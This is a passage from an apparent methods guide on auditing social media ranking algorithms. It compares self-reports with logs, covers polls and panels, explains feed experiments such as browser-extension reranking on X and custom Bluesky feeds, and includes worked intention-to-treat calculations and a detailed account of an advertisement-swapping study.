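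The two methods also gave different results for the same feeds. The adolescents recalled nearly five times as many unhealthy food brands as healthy ones, but recognised only about twice as many. Asking people to name brands would therefore make junk food seem more dominant in the feed than using a list would. If a log exists, auditors should use it instead of people's memories to estimate the mix of advertisements.

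Memory for pictures is very good for the first few minutes. In *#foodie*, an experiment with Instagram posts, participants spent about five minutes on maths problems before the memory test, because their scores might otherwise have been too close to perfect to compare. They then judged 200 images, half of them new. People answering questions about last week's feed will do worse, so each audit has to include decoys to measure its own error rates.

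### Asking people how much they use a platform

Auditors often want to know how heavily someone uses a platform, since heavy users see more of whatever it promotes. Asking them is easy, but their answers are not very accurate. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged media use, covering about 52,000 people. The average correlation was 0.38, which means that differences in reported use account for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the differences in logged use.

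Parry and colleagues also compared the averages, which could have been right even if individuals were wrong. The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. Of the other 46, half were too high and half too low. Researchers therefore can't correct self-reports by assuming that everyone underestimates by a fixed amount.

Vague answer options hide even more of the variation in what people were shown. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026), in *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, asked 103 people, mostly young women, how often they had used TikTok in the past month, and compared the answers with their TikTok data files. People who reported more use tended to get more videos, with a correlation of 0.55. But two participants who both answered "sometimes" had received 99 and 19,526 videos, the latter about 650 a day.

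People seem to be better at comparing their own app use from day to day than at comparing it with other people's. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study by Irmer and Schmiedek in which participants rated their use of several apps every day. For TikTok, the correlation between ratings and logged time was 0.58 across people and 0.93 within the same person from day to day. This favours study designs that follow people over time.

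Recent use is also easier to report. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* tracked the phones of 495 adolescents, who averaged 1.64 hours of social media. They reported an average of 1.44 hours when asked about the past year and 1.63 when asked again after the tracking. The second average is almost exactly right, although errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

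In the same study, past-year self-reports of phone use correlated slightly with internalising symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, but tracked use did not. This may be because people who feel bad remember their phone use differently. Random errors in a measure usually weaken its correlation with other things, but errors that depend on mood can make self-reported use correlate with mood even when actual use does not.

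### Tired, tactful and missing respondents

People get bored answering many questions, and four questions about each of 15 posts come to 60 answers. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* limited its curation task to 15 posts, partly to spare participants effort. In a longer audit, it may be better to ask about five posts a day for a week than about 35 at once, although some participants will then skip days.

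People also give answers that make them look good, a tendency called social desirability bias. *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children* lists it, along with faulty recall, among the weaknesses of self-reported phone use, and parents of small children have an obvious reason to understate theirs. Replacing self-reports with a log solves the problem for screen time but not for preferences, because a log can show that someone watched a cruel video to the end but not whether they were sincere in answering "I don't want to see this". Private online forms and neutral wording should make it easier to admit to unflattering preferences.

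Refusals to take part can distort results more than inaccurate answers do. Griffiths and colleagues cite studies in which only 13 to 35% of participants complied when researchers asked them to find and upload their phone's usage records. As with browser extensions, the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and a larger sample of the same kind of people won't correct for that difference.

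*Lonely Individuals Show Distinct Patterns of Social Media Engagement* (2025) tracked a German panel of gig workers who often take online surveys. It cites earlier work that found such panels similar to untracked people in their attitudes to privacy. That removes one reason to expect bias, but gig workers who take surveys for money may still have unusual working hours, interests and feeds.

A panel that starts out representative can become unrepresentative as people leave. For example, a panel of 1,000 people might include 200 who are hostile to the other party at the start. Over three months, their feeds make another 50 hostile, raising the true share from 20% to 25%. If half of the 250 hostile members stop answering and everyone else stays, the final survey finds 125 hostile people among 875, or 14%, and the researchers would report that hostility had fallen. They can compare the first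 answers of people who left with those of people who stayed, then give more weight to the people who stayed but resemble those who left. But this can't fully correct for the 50 who changed, because their first answers didn't show that they would become hostile.

### What opinion polls can tell an auditor

General polls avoid many of these problems because they are short and can reach a broad sample, but they cover different questions. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian article from 30 August about what appears to be the same poll, adds that the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age. In an earlier poll, YouGov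 found that 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic display and 30% chronological.

Going by these figures, a study that recruits students or heavy users will find more support for ranked feeds than the public expresses. The figures also suggest that many people would welcome a chronological option, even if they did not use it.

The poll doesn't show that 46% of people would be happier with a chronological feed. Respondents compared two kinds of feed in general, perhaps without having tried both recently, and may have been thinking of the platform that annoys them most. Sky TG24 suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. It is just as possible that people who like ranked feeds spend more time on them, while people who dislike them leave. Age could also explain the pattern if younger people use social media more and prefer ranked feeds. To distinguish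 between these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or assign people to feeds.

Polls are even less reliable as evidence of how a system works. *Confident kids, cautious elders* (Chung, November 2026) surveyed 1,205 American adults, who rated their own understanding of how algorithms select and rank content. They also answered questions that measured their actual awareness of filtering, automated decisions, data use and bias. Younger people rated their understanding significantly higher than older people did, but measured awareness was about the same at every age. The more platforms people used daily, the more their confidence exceeded their knowledge.

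Chung surveyed people only once, so the results don't show that heavy use causes overconfidence. They are still a good reason not to treat users as experts on how ranking works. If a 20-year-old says confidently that TikTok is hiding a topic, the auditor has learned what that person believes and has a hypothesis to check with test accounts or logs.

Surveys of perceived harm have the same limitation. *Perceptions of Health Misinformation on Social Media*, which analysed a national American health survey, acknowledges that answers about how much misinformation people notice can't establish how much they encountered. Someone who reports a great deal of it may have a feed that contains a lot of it, may be unusually good at spotting false claims, or may apply the word to anything they disagree with.

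### Joining a panel to logs

Researchers can combine a panel with tracking without changing anyone's feed. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) did this with two American panels run by the polling company YouGov. One covered the 2020 presidential election in five waves about two weeks apart, and the other covered the COVID-19 pandemic in seven monthly waves. Members let YouGov record the apps and websites they used. The tracked panels began with 700 and 1,200 people, and the researchers could compute social media use for 624 and 1,010 of them.

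Before each wave, Li and colleagues looked for news stories that had attracted heavy engagement on social media and wrote a short statement of each story's central claim, some true and some false. Participants rated each statement on a six-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". The researchers turned the ratings into a score for telling true from false, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was around 0.75. Including true statements matters because a person who disbelieves everything would look well informed on a test of only false statements.

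They then tested whether these scores were related to the use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram, which they measured both by asking people and from the logs. The log measures were time spent, number of visits, and number of different hours in which a person visited. None of these was significantly related to the score in either panel.

The results were slightly different for self-reported use. People who reported using YouTube more were slightly better at judging the news in both panels (coefficients of 0.011 and 0.008), as were people who reported using Twitter more during the pandemic (0.008). Li and colleagues suspect that these small associations come from known biases in self-reports, though they acknowledge that the logs may have missed some devices. A study with only a questionnaire would have linked YouTube use to slightly better judgement of the news.

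Both panels consisted of volunteers, and they provide weaker evidence about cause than an experiment would. The statistical model compared each person's own survey waves, which controls for traits that stay the same, such as education, but not for things that change at the same time as social media use. In the week of a presidential debate, for example, someone may spend more time on Twitter and also read more newspapers. If the newspapers improved their score while Twitter lowered it, the two effects could cancel out and leave no association. Cause could also run the other way, if people go online to check rumours they are unsure about.

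Random assignment deals with both problems, because chance alone decides who gets which feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), for instance, randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. With this design, newspaper readers would be about equally common in both groups, and a user's interest in a rumour could not affect which feed they got.

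Li and colleagues also measured time on each platform, not exposure to particular posts. Two people who each spend an hour on Facebook count as the same even if one sees recipes and the other sees conspiracy theories. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this matters, because in its platform data the average user saw little content from untrustworthy sources and exposure was highly concentrated. A panel of 624 people may include only a few of the most exposed users, and Li and colleagues accept that the relation could be different for them.

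## Changing what people see and measuring their response

Random assignment only works if somebody can change the feeds, and outside researchers don't run the platform. They have five main ways around this:

| Design | Who controls the ranking | How realistic it is | Causal claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit followed by a separate experiment | Researchers, but only inside the experiment | Low, since people see selected content in a survey or mock-up | Seeing this content changes this response |
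| Reordering in the user's browser | The platform chooses posts, then researchers rearrange them | Fairly high, but only on computers | Moving these posts changes the responses of people who install the software |
| Paying users to switch a setting | The platform | High | Getting one of the platform's settings instead of another changes the response |
| Experiment run with the platform | The platform's staff, as agreed with the researchers | High | The change that the platform agreed to test changes the response |
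| Custom feed on an open network | Researchers | High for people who already use that network | This ranking changes responses on that network |

In *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues rated seven kinds of social media experiment on nine properties, including realism, control and independence from the platform. They rated the settings that researchers control most, such as surveys and simulations, as the least realistic. The ratings are their own judgements on a three-point scale, but this pattern is hard to dispute. Researchers can decide everything about a mock feed because it contains none of the participant's friends or history.

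### Testing the effect in a separate experiment

The simplest way to add a user audit to an algorithm audit is to run an ordinary experiment afterwards. Metaxa and colleagues did this in *An Image of Society* (2021), a study of gender and race in image search results for occupations.

An earlier study of image search, by Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), also paired an audit with an experiment. According to *Fairness in Image Search* (2023), the audit covered 45 occupations. Women made up 11% of the top 100 Google images for "CEO", although 27% of American chief executives were women. For authors, women made up 25% of the images and 56% of the profession. Seeing skewed results shifted people's perceptions of an occupation by about 7%, at least in the short term.

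Such an experiment shows that images can change what people believe about a job, and the audit shows which images Google returned. To conclude that Google changed the public's beliefs, researchers must also assume that people look at their own search results about as closely as participants look at images in a study, and that the effect lasts beyond the session.

The experiment should also use the proportions that the audit found. Suppose one group sees only male chief executives and another sees only female ones, and their estimates of the percentage of chief executives who are women then differ by 20 points. The gap between Google's 11% and the real 27% is 16 points, about a sixth of the 100-point gap between what the two groups saw. If the effect is proportional, Google's results lower people's estimates by about 3 points. Showing one group 11% women and the other 27% would avoid that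 assumption, but researchers would need many more participants to detect such a small difference.

This design works well for image search because a page of results looks much the same in a survey as it does on Google. It works less well for feeds, because a feed's effects may come from weeks of posts by people the user knows.

### When users change the algorithm

Researchers can also change what people do and measure how the algorithm responds. *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023) did this on r/worldnews, a Reddit news forum that had 14 million members. Readers there vote on articles, and an algorithm uses the votes to decide which appear near the top.

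Matias posted messages in discussions of articles from unreliable sources. Some encouraged readers to check the facts, while others encouraged them to check the facts and vote. As Matias explained in *Nudging Algorithms by Influencing Human Behavior* (2020), either message could have backfired, because an algorithm might treat fact-checking activity as a sign of popularity and promote the article that readers were debunking.

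That did not happen. Across 1,104 discussions, the messages increased fact-checking and reduced vote scores on average. Nieman Lab's *Reddit's /r/worldnews community used a series of nudges to push users* (2017), an early report on the experiment, says that encouraging fact-checking doubled the number of comments with links and halved the articles' scores. Over time, the fact-checking message lowered articles' rankings by as much as 25 places on average, enough to move an article off the front page.

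The forum's default ranking is the same for every reader, so researchers need to record only one position for each article. On a personalised feed, they would need to record an article's position for many users, and would face all the difficulties of collecting feeds.

Matias's result also matters for experiments that change feeds. If people who see fewer hostile posts also like fewer of them, the platform's model may predict less interest, and the platform may then show them even fewer. The measured effect would then include both the person's response and the platform's. The platform's contribution may be small over a week but could be substantial over six months.

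### Switching a setting, or working with the platform

Researchers can pay people to switch a setting, as Gauthier and colleagues did in their experiment with X's two feeds. This method requires no special software. Participants keep their own accounts and see the platform's real feeds on both their phones and computers.

However, researchers can test only the settings a platform already offers, and two settings usually differ in several ways. X's ranked feed adds posts by strangers, leaves out some posts by followed accounts and changes the order of the rest. If the two groups end up with different opinions, researchers can't tell which of these differences caused it. Participants also know which feed they have, and some will switch back.

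The platform itself can test much narrower changes, such as a different weight for replies, on far more people. *It's the Algorithm* describes an experiment designed with DuckDuckGo, a search engine that handles nearly 100 million queries a day. The experiment tested information panels, a module of trustworthy news, and a ranking that demoted misinformation, in six languages and ten countries. Meta's experiments with academics during the 2020 US election are the best-known example on social media.

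The main drawback is that researchers lose independence. Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that the company has to approve and implement each change, so nobody else can repeat the experiment without a new agreement. They also argue that a handful of companies choosing partners case by case could never meet the demand from researchers around the world.

### Reordering X inside the browser

A browser extension lets researchers change a feed without the platform's permission. Lam and colleagues used one to swap advertisements, and Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one to rearrange posts on X. They first described their experiment in a 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, then published it in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

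The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans from two online survey panels in July and August 2024. At least 5% of a participant's feed had to be about politics or social issues, which excluded about a quarter of the people screened. Participants agreed to use X every day, and only in a web browser. The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three to get a baseline.

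Whenever a participant loaded the ranked feed, X sent a batch of about 35 posts, including five advertisements. The extension intercepted the batch and passed it to the researchers' server, where a small classifier picked out the political posts. A language model, GPT-3.5, then checked each political post for eight features, such as dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and distrust of people in general. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. Before the intervention, hostile posts made up 10.6% of the average feed.

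There were two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the reduced-exposure experiment, which 727 people completed, the server moved hostile posts down the feed by a distance that depended on their position and their score:

places moved = position × score × 10

A post in third place with five of the eight features would therefore move down 150 places. Participants could still reach it if they scrolled far enough, but their exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% compared with the control group.

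In the increased-exposure experiment, which 529 people completed, the researchers had no access to X's inventory, so they used hostile posts that X had recommended in the past 24 hours to other participants with the same political leaning. They inserted one at a random position in roughly every 30 posts, which raised exposure by 23%.

Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, both in a survey on the day after the experiment and in short questions that the extension placed in the feed. The questions in the feed also asked about emotions. Piccardi and colleagues found these differences from the control groups:

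| Outcome, in points out of 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All eight differences are statistically significant, but the two in the first row are only just so. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from −4.79 to −0.17, so the true effects could be close to zero or twice as large as the estimates. The intervention had no effect on how calm or excited people felt. In the final survey, which asked about emotions over the past week, the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant.

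The two experiments changed warmth by similar amounts but changed exposure by very different amounts. Participants viewed about 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile at the baseline rate. By these averages, the reduced-exposure experiment removed about 15 hostile posts a day, while the increased-exposure experiment added about 4. Each added post may have had a stronger effect, because the researchers chose from the 100 highest-scoring posts available. But the confidence intervals are wide enough that the real effects may not have been similar.

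Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in polarisation in the United States. This comparison indicates the size of the effect but not its duration, and they took their final measurement one day after the experiment.

The evidence on how much people used X is less clear. The preprint reports no significant effect on time spent, number of visits, or the rates at which people liked and reshared posts. But according to ScienceBlog's account of the published version, people with fewer hostile posts in their feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. Both versions describe the same experiment, so the difference presumably comes from the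 analysis, which suggests that any effect on use is small.

The experiment provides good evidence that moving hostile posts changes people's feelings, but weaker evidence about X's own ranking. The researchers measured how many hostile posts X showed people but didn't compare this with a baseline feed. They argue that ranking by engagement probably amplifies hostile posts, because participants engaged more with political posts than with others. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, so the argument only supports the claim that such ranking amplifies political posts in general. Milli and colleagues had a baseline feed for comparison, so they provide more direct evidence that the ranking favoured angry posts.

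### What participants knew

Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds. If they guessed the study's purpose, they might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect.

Knowing about the alteration can't alone explain the results, because the control groups knew as much as the treated groups. According to The Decoder, participants didn't know whether they would see more hostile posts or fewer. A demand effect would require treated participants to notice the change in their feeds, work out its direction and adjust their answers. In the final survey, 74% said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X, and others guessed changes that the researchers hadn't made.

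That is fairly reassuring but not conclusive, since someone can sense that their feed has become nicer without attributing it to the extension. Asking participants to guess their group would have been a better test. With two groups of equal size, about half should guess right by chance, so a much higher share would suggest that people could tell.

The questions inside the feed have another weakness. In the reduced-exposure experiment, the control group saw the question directly below a hostile post, which the extension had moved away for the treated group. The effect on warmth was 3.24 points when measured in the feed and 2.11 points the next day, so the larger figure may include a brief reaction to that one post.

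Awareness could also make the results less typical of ordinary use. Participants got a daily email reminding them to check their feed and, if they opened the chronological feed, a message encouraging them to return to the ranked one. People who read X partly because researchers are paying them may read it more or less attentively than usual. This would affect both groups, so the comparison between them would remain fair, but the intervention could have a different effect on people who use X of their own accord.

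When researchers pay people to switch a setting, they can't hide the treatment. Someone who turns on a chronological feed may have read that such feeds are healthier. Extensions and custom feeds let researchers tell people about the study without revealing who is in which group. In a 2024 experiment on Bluesky, researchers told participants that they were interested in how different feeds affect people's experience, and that participants might or might not notice a difference in theirs, according to the supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026).

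### People who don't use the feed they were assigned

Some participants ignore their assignment. Suppose researchers pay half of their participants to use a new feed and the other half to keep the old one. Logs show that 90% of the first group and 10% of the second use the new feed. At the end, the first group feels 4 points warmer towards the other party. That 4-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect, because it compares people by the feed the researchers assigned them, whether or not they used it:

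intention-to-treat effect = average outcome of everyone assigned the new feed − average outcome of everyone assigned the old feed

The average effect of being assigned the new feed includes people who would have had the same feed in either group, so it is usually smaller than the effect of the new feed on people who followed their assignment. To estimate this second effect, researchers sort participants into types by what they would do under each assignment. Compliers use whichever feed they are assigned. Always-takers use the new feed and never-takers use the old one, regardless of assignment.

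Researchers can't identify every participant's type, but they can work out how common each type is. The 10% who used the new feed despite being assigned the old one are always-takers. Because assignment was random, about 10% of the group assigned the new feed must be always-takers too. Since 90% of that group used the new feed, about 80% are compliers, and the 10% who didn't use it are never-takers.

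The assignment changed nothing for always-takers and never-takers, so the whole 4-point difference must come from the 80% who are compliers:

4 = 0.80 × effect on compliers + 0.10 × 0 + 0.10 × 0

The effect on compliers is 4 / 0.80 = 5 points. In general,

effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect / (share using the new feed in the first group − share using it in the second)

Comparing everyone who used the new feed with everyone who used the old one gives the wrong answer. The numbers below, which are consistent with the example so far, show why. They are each type's average warmth towards the other party.

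| Type | Share | Warmth if assigned the new feed | Warmth if assigned the old feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 80% | 55 | 50 |
| Always-takers | 10% | 70 | 70 |
| Never-takers | 10% | 30 | 30 |
| Whole group | 100% | 54 | 50 |

People who used the new feed average 58, and people who used the old feed average 46. This 12-point difference is more than twice the true effect on compliers, because the new-feed group includes the always-takers, who were warm towards the other party to begin with, and the old-feed group includes the never-takers. Dropping everyone who disobeyed their assignment still overstates the effect, giving a difference of about 9 points.

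The calculation of the 5-point effect depends on several assumptions:

- Chance decided the assignment, and people didn't drop out of the two groups for different reasons.
- The assignment affected people only through the feed they used. If the request to switch feeds made never-takers think about politics and feel 3 points warmer, they would contribute 0.3 points to the difference, and the true effect on compliers would be (4 − 0.3) / 0.80, or about 4.6 points.
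- Nobody did the opposite of what they were assigned in both cases, using the new feed only if asked to keep the old one.
- One participant's assignment didn't affect another's outcome. Friends in different groups who share posts with each other would violate this assumption.

The assignment must also change how many people use the new feed, preferably by a lot. If only 15% of the first group and 5% of the second used it, researchers would have to multiply the intention-to-treat effect and its margin of error by ten.

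Which effect to report depends on the question. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of offering people the same payment to switch, whether or not they accept. The effect on compliers is the effect of the new feed on people who would accept such an offer. Neither tells us what would happen if the platform imposed the new feed on everyone, because never-takers would then have to use it too and might react differently.

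Participants rarely receive either all of an intervention or none of it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. On average, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by about 1.5 points out of 100. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use takes place, so nearly everyone in the treated groups still saw some unaltered feeds. If participants did half of their scrolling on computers and the effect were proportional to use, changing all of their feeds would double the effect to about 3 points. That estimate relies on a guess about how the effect grows with exposure. Dividing by the share of compliers can't replace the guess, because that method assumes each person either complied fully or not at all.

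Stray and colleagues also analysed only the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week and completed at least one survey, out of 17,095 who installed it. A strict intention-to-treat comparison would have included everyone assigned to a group. If one of the rankings had annoyed people into leaving, those who stayed would no longer be comparable with the control group. The researchers checked for this and found no sign of it.

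### Custom feeds on an open network

Bluesky, a social network that looks much like X, lets anyone publish a feed with its own ranking. Bluesky itself supplies some feeds, including a ranked one called Discover and a chronological one called Following. Users can subscribe to as many feeds as they like and switch between them in the app.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose using this openness to run "open platform field experiments", in which researchers replace part of a live social network for people who agree to take part. They can replace feeds, the app itself (its code is public), and the services that attach labels such as "spam" to posts. Everyone else keeps the original versions, which can also serve as the control condition.

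This gives researchers more control than an extension. Piccardi and colleagues had to take hostile posts from other participants' feeds because they couldn't see all the posts X had available. Bluesky publishes a stream of posts, likes, reposts and follows from across the network. A custom feed can select posts from the whole stream, and auditors should be able to compare what a feed showed with what it could have shown. The public stream doesn't record what people looked at, but a modified app can record which posts appeared on screen and for how long.

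Condom-Tibau and colleagues illustrate this kind of experiment with a plan to test whether warning labels discourage people from sharing misinformation. The researchers would build a labelling service that reads the public stream and marks false posts, along with a version of the app that shows the labels to some participants and hides them from others. Participants would consent when they installed the app. When someone tried to repost misinformation, the app would appear to repost it but wouldn't, to avoid spreading it. The app would also hide participants' new posts from everyone outside the study, because those people hadn't agreed to take part.

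These precautions make the experiment less realistic. Someone whose friends suddenly stop replying may post less, or realise that something is wrong. Condom-Tibau and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to balance the precautions against realism.

Open networks also have disadvantages that careful design can't remove. Treated and untreated users follow and repost each other, so the treatment can affect the control group too. Unlike a platform, researchers can't enrol people without telling them, and they have fewer users to recruit from. They also need considerable technical skill. Anyone who distributes a modified Bluesky app has to replace its branding, its privacy documents and its systems for collecting data and reporting errors, then keep everything running until the study ends. The network also still depends on one company, Bluesky Social, which maintains the servers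 and could change the rules.

Researchers have already run experiments with custom feeds. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, describe a feed of academic papers that attracted regular users without payment. They warn that results may not apply elsewhere, because users of Bluesky or of a particular feed may be unusual. They also mention symbiosis bias, which arises when the algorithms in an experiment learn from each other's users. For example, if a new ranking learns from clicks on the old one, the experiment doesn't show how the new ranking would perform on its own.

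The Bluesky experiment with the carefully worded instructions was much larger. Brady, Doyle and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by engagement to imitate the major platforms, another was chronological, and the third gave less weight to politically extreme users. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), engagement ranking amplified toxic and emotional political content, and the third feed reduced this without making people enjoy Bluesky less.

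This experiment has both halves of a sociotechnical audit, since the researchers measured what each ranking showed people and how they responded. But the researchers audited their own system. The university presents the results as evidence about major platforms' algorithms, which is justified only to the extent that the imitation resembles the originals. Copying X's published weights wouldn't be enough to ensure that, because Bluesky's public stream has no data on how X's users behave.

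## A complete example: swapping people's advertisements

Outsiders can't rebuild the systems that choose a person's advertisements, because dozens of companies run them on data they don't share. Lam and colleagues avoided this problem by showing one volunteer the advertisements that those systems had picked for another. They wanted to know whether advertisements work better on the people they are targeted at, since advertising companies justify a great deal of tracking by assuming this.

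### From 5,600 people to 244

The researchers recruited on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. A one-minute questionnaire, answered by 5,600 people, screened for American adults who regularly used a computer and had Chrome as their main browser. Of these, 1,310 signed up. The researchers had estimated from a pilot that they needed at least 200 participants, but they offered 600 places because they expected many people to drop out. They accepted all 247 applicants who did not identify as white, then chose white applicants at random while balancing men against women and non-binary people.

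| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the software | 402 | 67% |
| Completed the observation week | 344 | 86% |
| Answered the midpoint survey | 319 | 93% |
| Completed the swap week | 251 | 79% |
| Answered the final survey | 244 | 97% |

Participants got $10 for setting up and $10 for each survey, and few skipped a survey. The study lost most people during the two weeks of browsing, when some didn't keep the software running or saw too few advertisements. It lost 68 people in the swap week and 58 in the observation week. Unfamiliar advertisements may have driven a few away, but people also tend to drop out of any study as it goes on.

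People who object strongly to tracking probably didn't sign up, although their opinion of targeting would have been useful.

### How the swap worked

Lam and colleagues built a system called Intervenr for the study. It consists of a Chrome extension, a server with a website for participants, and scripts that process the data overnight. The extension's ad detection comes from AdNauseam, an open-source ad blocker.

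In the first week, the extension recorded each advertisement, whether it entered the visible part of the page, and whether the participant clicked it, without changing the page. The server had already paired participants at random. In the second week, whenever a page loaded an advertisement, the extension recorded it and replaced it with one that the server supplied from the partner's collection. Participants could log in to the website and delete anything they didn't want to share. A quarter did, typically deleting about nine advertisements.

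The researchers chose swapping over showing everyone random advertisements because a partner's advertisements are a realistic set that a real person received. Random pairing also produced a mix of very similar and very different pairs.

Besides removing the use of personal data, the swap could separate advertisements from the pages they were chosen to match. An advertisement for running shoes placed beside an article about marathons, for example, could appear beside an article about tax after the swap. Lam and colleagues accept this, and use "targeting" to mean everything that determined who got which advertisement.

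To check how many advertisements the extension detected, a member of the team visited 150 pages that participants had viewed and counted the advertisements by hand. The extension had detected a median of about 80%. It couldn't replace advertisements it didn't detect, so participants probably kept seeing some of their own during the swap week.

### The questions

Each survey began with a collage of up to 40 advertisements that the participant had seen in the past week. Participants estimated how many they recognised. They also rated their interest in the advertisements and how well they felt the advertisements represented them, on scales from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral.

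Then came an item-level survey, with the same three questions about single advertisements. The researchers drew these from six categories, made up of the three types below, each divided into advertisements with and without people in them:

| Midpoint survey | Final survey |
|---|---|
| Own, seen | Partner's, seen |
| Own, loaded but never scrolled into view | Own, removed by the extension |
| Partner's, not seen | Partner's, not seen |

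With up to four advertisements from each category, a participant answered questions about at most 24. The unseen ones acted as decoys.

### The first week: how well targeting worked

After a week of normal browsing, participants rated their own advertisements 3.89 for interest and 4.10 for representation, both close to neutral. They saw only 27% of the advertisements that their pages loaded, and they clicked 0.057% of those they saw, or about one in 1,750. The full sample of 244 people produced 123 clicks in two weeks, far too few to compare one kind of advertisement with another, so surveys were the only practical way to measure a response.

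Participants said they recognised 40.9% of the advertisements they had seen, but also 20.8% of those they hadn't. The correction for false alarms used earlier for fake news headlines gives (0.409 − 0.208) / (1 − 0.208), so they remembered about 25% of the advertisements they had seen.

Testing whether targeting works requires comparing the interest rating of 3.89 with a baseline, here the rating for the partner's advertisements, because any set of advertisements might score about the same. In the midpoint survey, before the extension had shown participants any of their partner's advertisements, they rated these lower than their own for interest, representation and recognition. The statistical model accounted for participants having seen some of their own advertisements and none of their partner's. This is good evidence that targeting matches people to advertisements, because the same people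 rated both kinds in one sitting.

### The second week: what the swap did

| | After own advertisements | After partner's advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Interest (collage, 1 to 7) | 3.89 | 2.74 |
| Representation (collage, 1 to 7) | 4.10 | 2.77 |
| Seen advertisements recognised | 40.9% | 43.0% |
| Unseen advertisements "recognised" | 20.8% | 27.4% |

Interest fell by 0.56 SD and representation by 0.63 SD. Both are large changes for a week, and the single-advertisement questions gave similar results.

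False recognition may have risen because the unseen advertisements in the final survey included some that the participant would have received without the extension. Lam and colleagues suggest that these looked familiar because they resembled the participant's usual advertisements. Participants may also have seen some of them on their phones, in which case the recognition wasn't false.

An earlier survey experiment, *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2021), made a similar comparison without changing anyone's browser. It asked participants about products from their own advertisements, competing products found by searching, and products from other participants' advertisements. Such a survey can measure a first reaction to somebody else's advertisements, but not the effects of seeing them for a week.

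### Differences by race and gender

Black participants were the most interested in their own advertisements, with an average rating of 5.00, compared with 3.70 to 3.84 for the other groups. Their interest also fell the most in the swap week, by 1.5 points, compared with 1.06 for white participants. Women's interest fell by 1.34 points and men's by 0.93. Lam and colleagues suggest that personalisation may be more valuable to people whom the social "default" leaves out, so they could lose more if all targeting were removed.

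The evidence for this is weak. Only 30 participants identified as Black and 13 as non-binary. In the test of how far interest fell, only the combination of race and gender had a significant effect, and it barely passed the usual threshold. The same test for representation found no significant effect.

The racial difference also depends on how the fall is measured, since interest dropped by 30% of its starting value among Black participants and 29% among white participants. After the swap, Black participants still averaged about 3.5 and white participants about 2.6. Black participants in this sample may have liked advertisements more, regardless of who had originally received them. The result for gender fits the researchers' interpretation better, because women were more interested than men before the swap and equally interested after it.

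### Did people get used to their partner's advertisements?

Between the two surveys, interest in the partner's advertisements rose by an average of 16.9% and representation by 17.7%, while interest in people's own advertisements fell by 1.6% and representation rose by 2.0%. Lam and colleagues conclude that people began to get used to their partner's advertisements within a week, and that much of targeting's success may come from repeated exposure. In *Broadening the Algorithm Auditing Lens to Investigate Targeted Advertising*, Lam (2023) goes further and describes repeated exposure, rather than any inherent benefit to users, as the likely reason that targeting works.

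Everyone swapped in the same week, and nobody kept their own advertisements for both weeks, so the study can't separate the effect of exposure from anything else that changed between the surveys. For example, participants had already seen some of their partner's advertisements in the midpoint survey, and people may rate unfamiliar material differently the second time they are asked.

The mix of questions also changed between surveys. At the midpoint, a participant who got the full 24 questions rated 16 of their own advertisements and 8 of their partner's. In the final survey, they rated 8 of their own and 16 of their partner's. This matters because a partner's advertisement may look worse among 16 that suit the participant than among 8.

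One result suggests that something besides the swap affected the ratings. Between the surveys, ratings rose for advertisements that showed people and fell for those that didn't. Each survey had the same balance of the two, and there is no obvious reason why the swap would change tastes in this way.

#### What the statistical model tested

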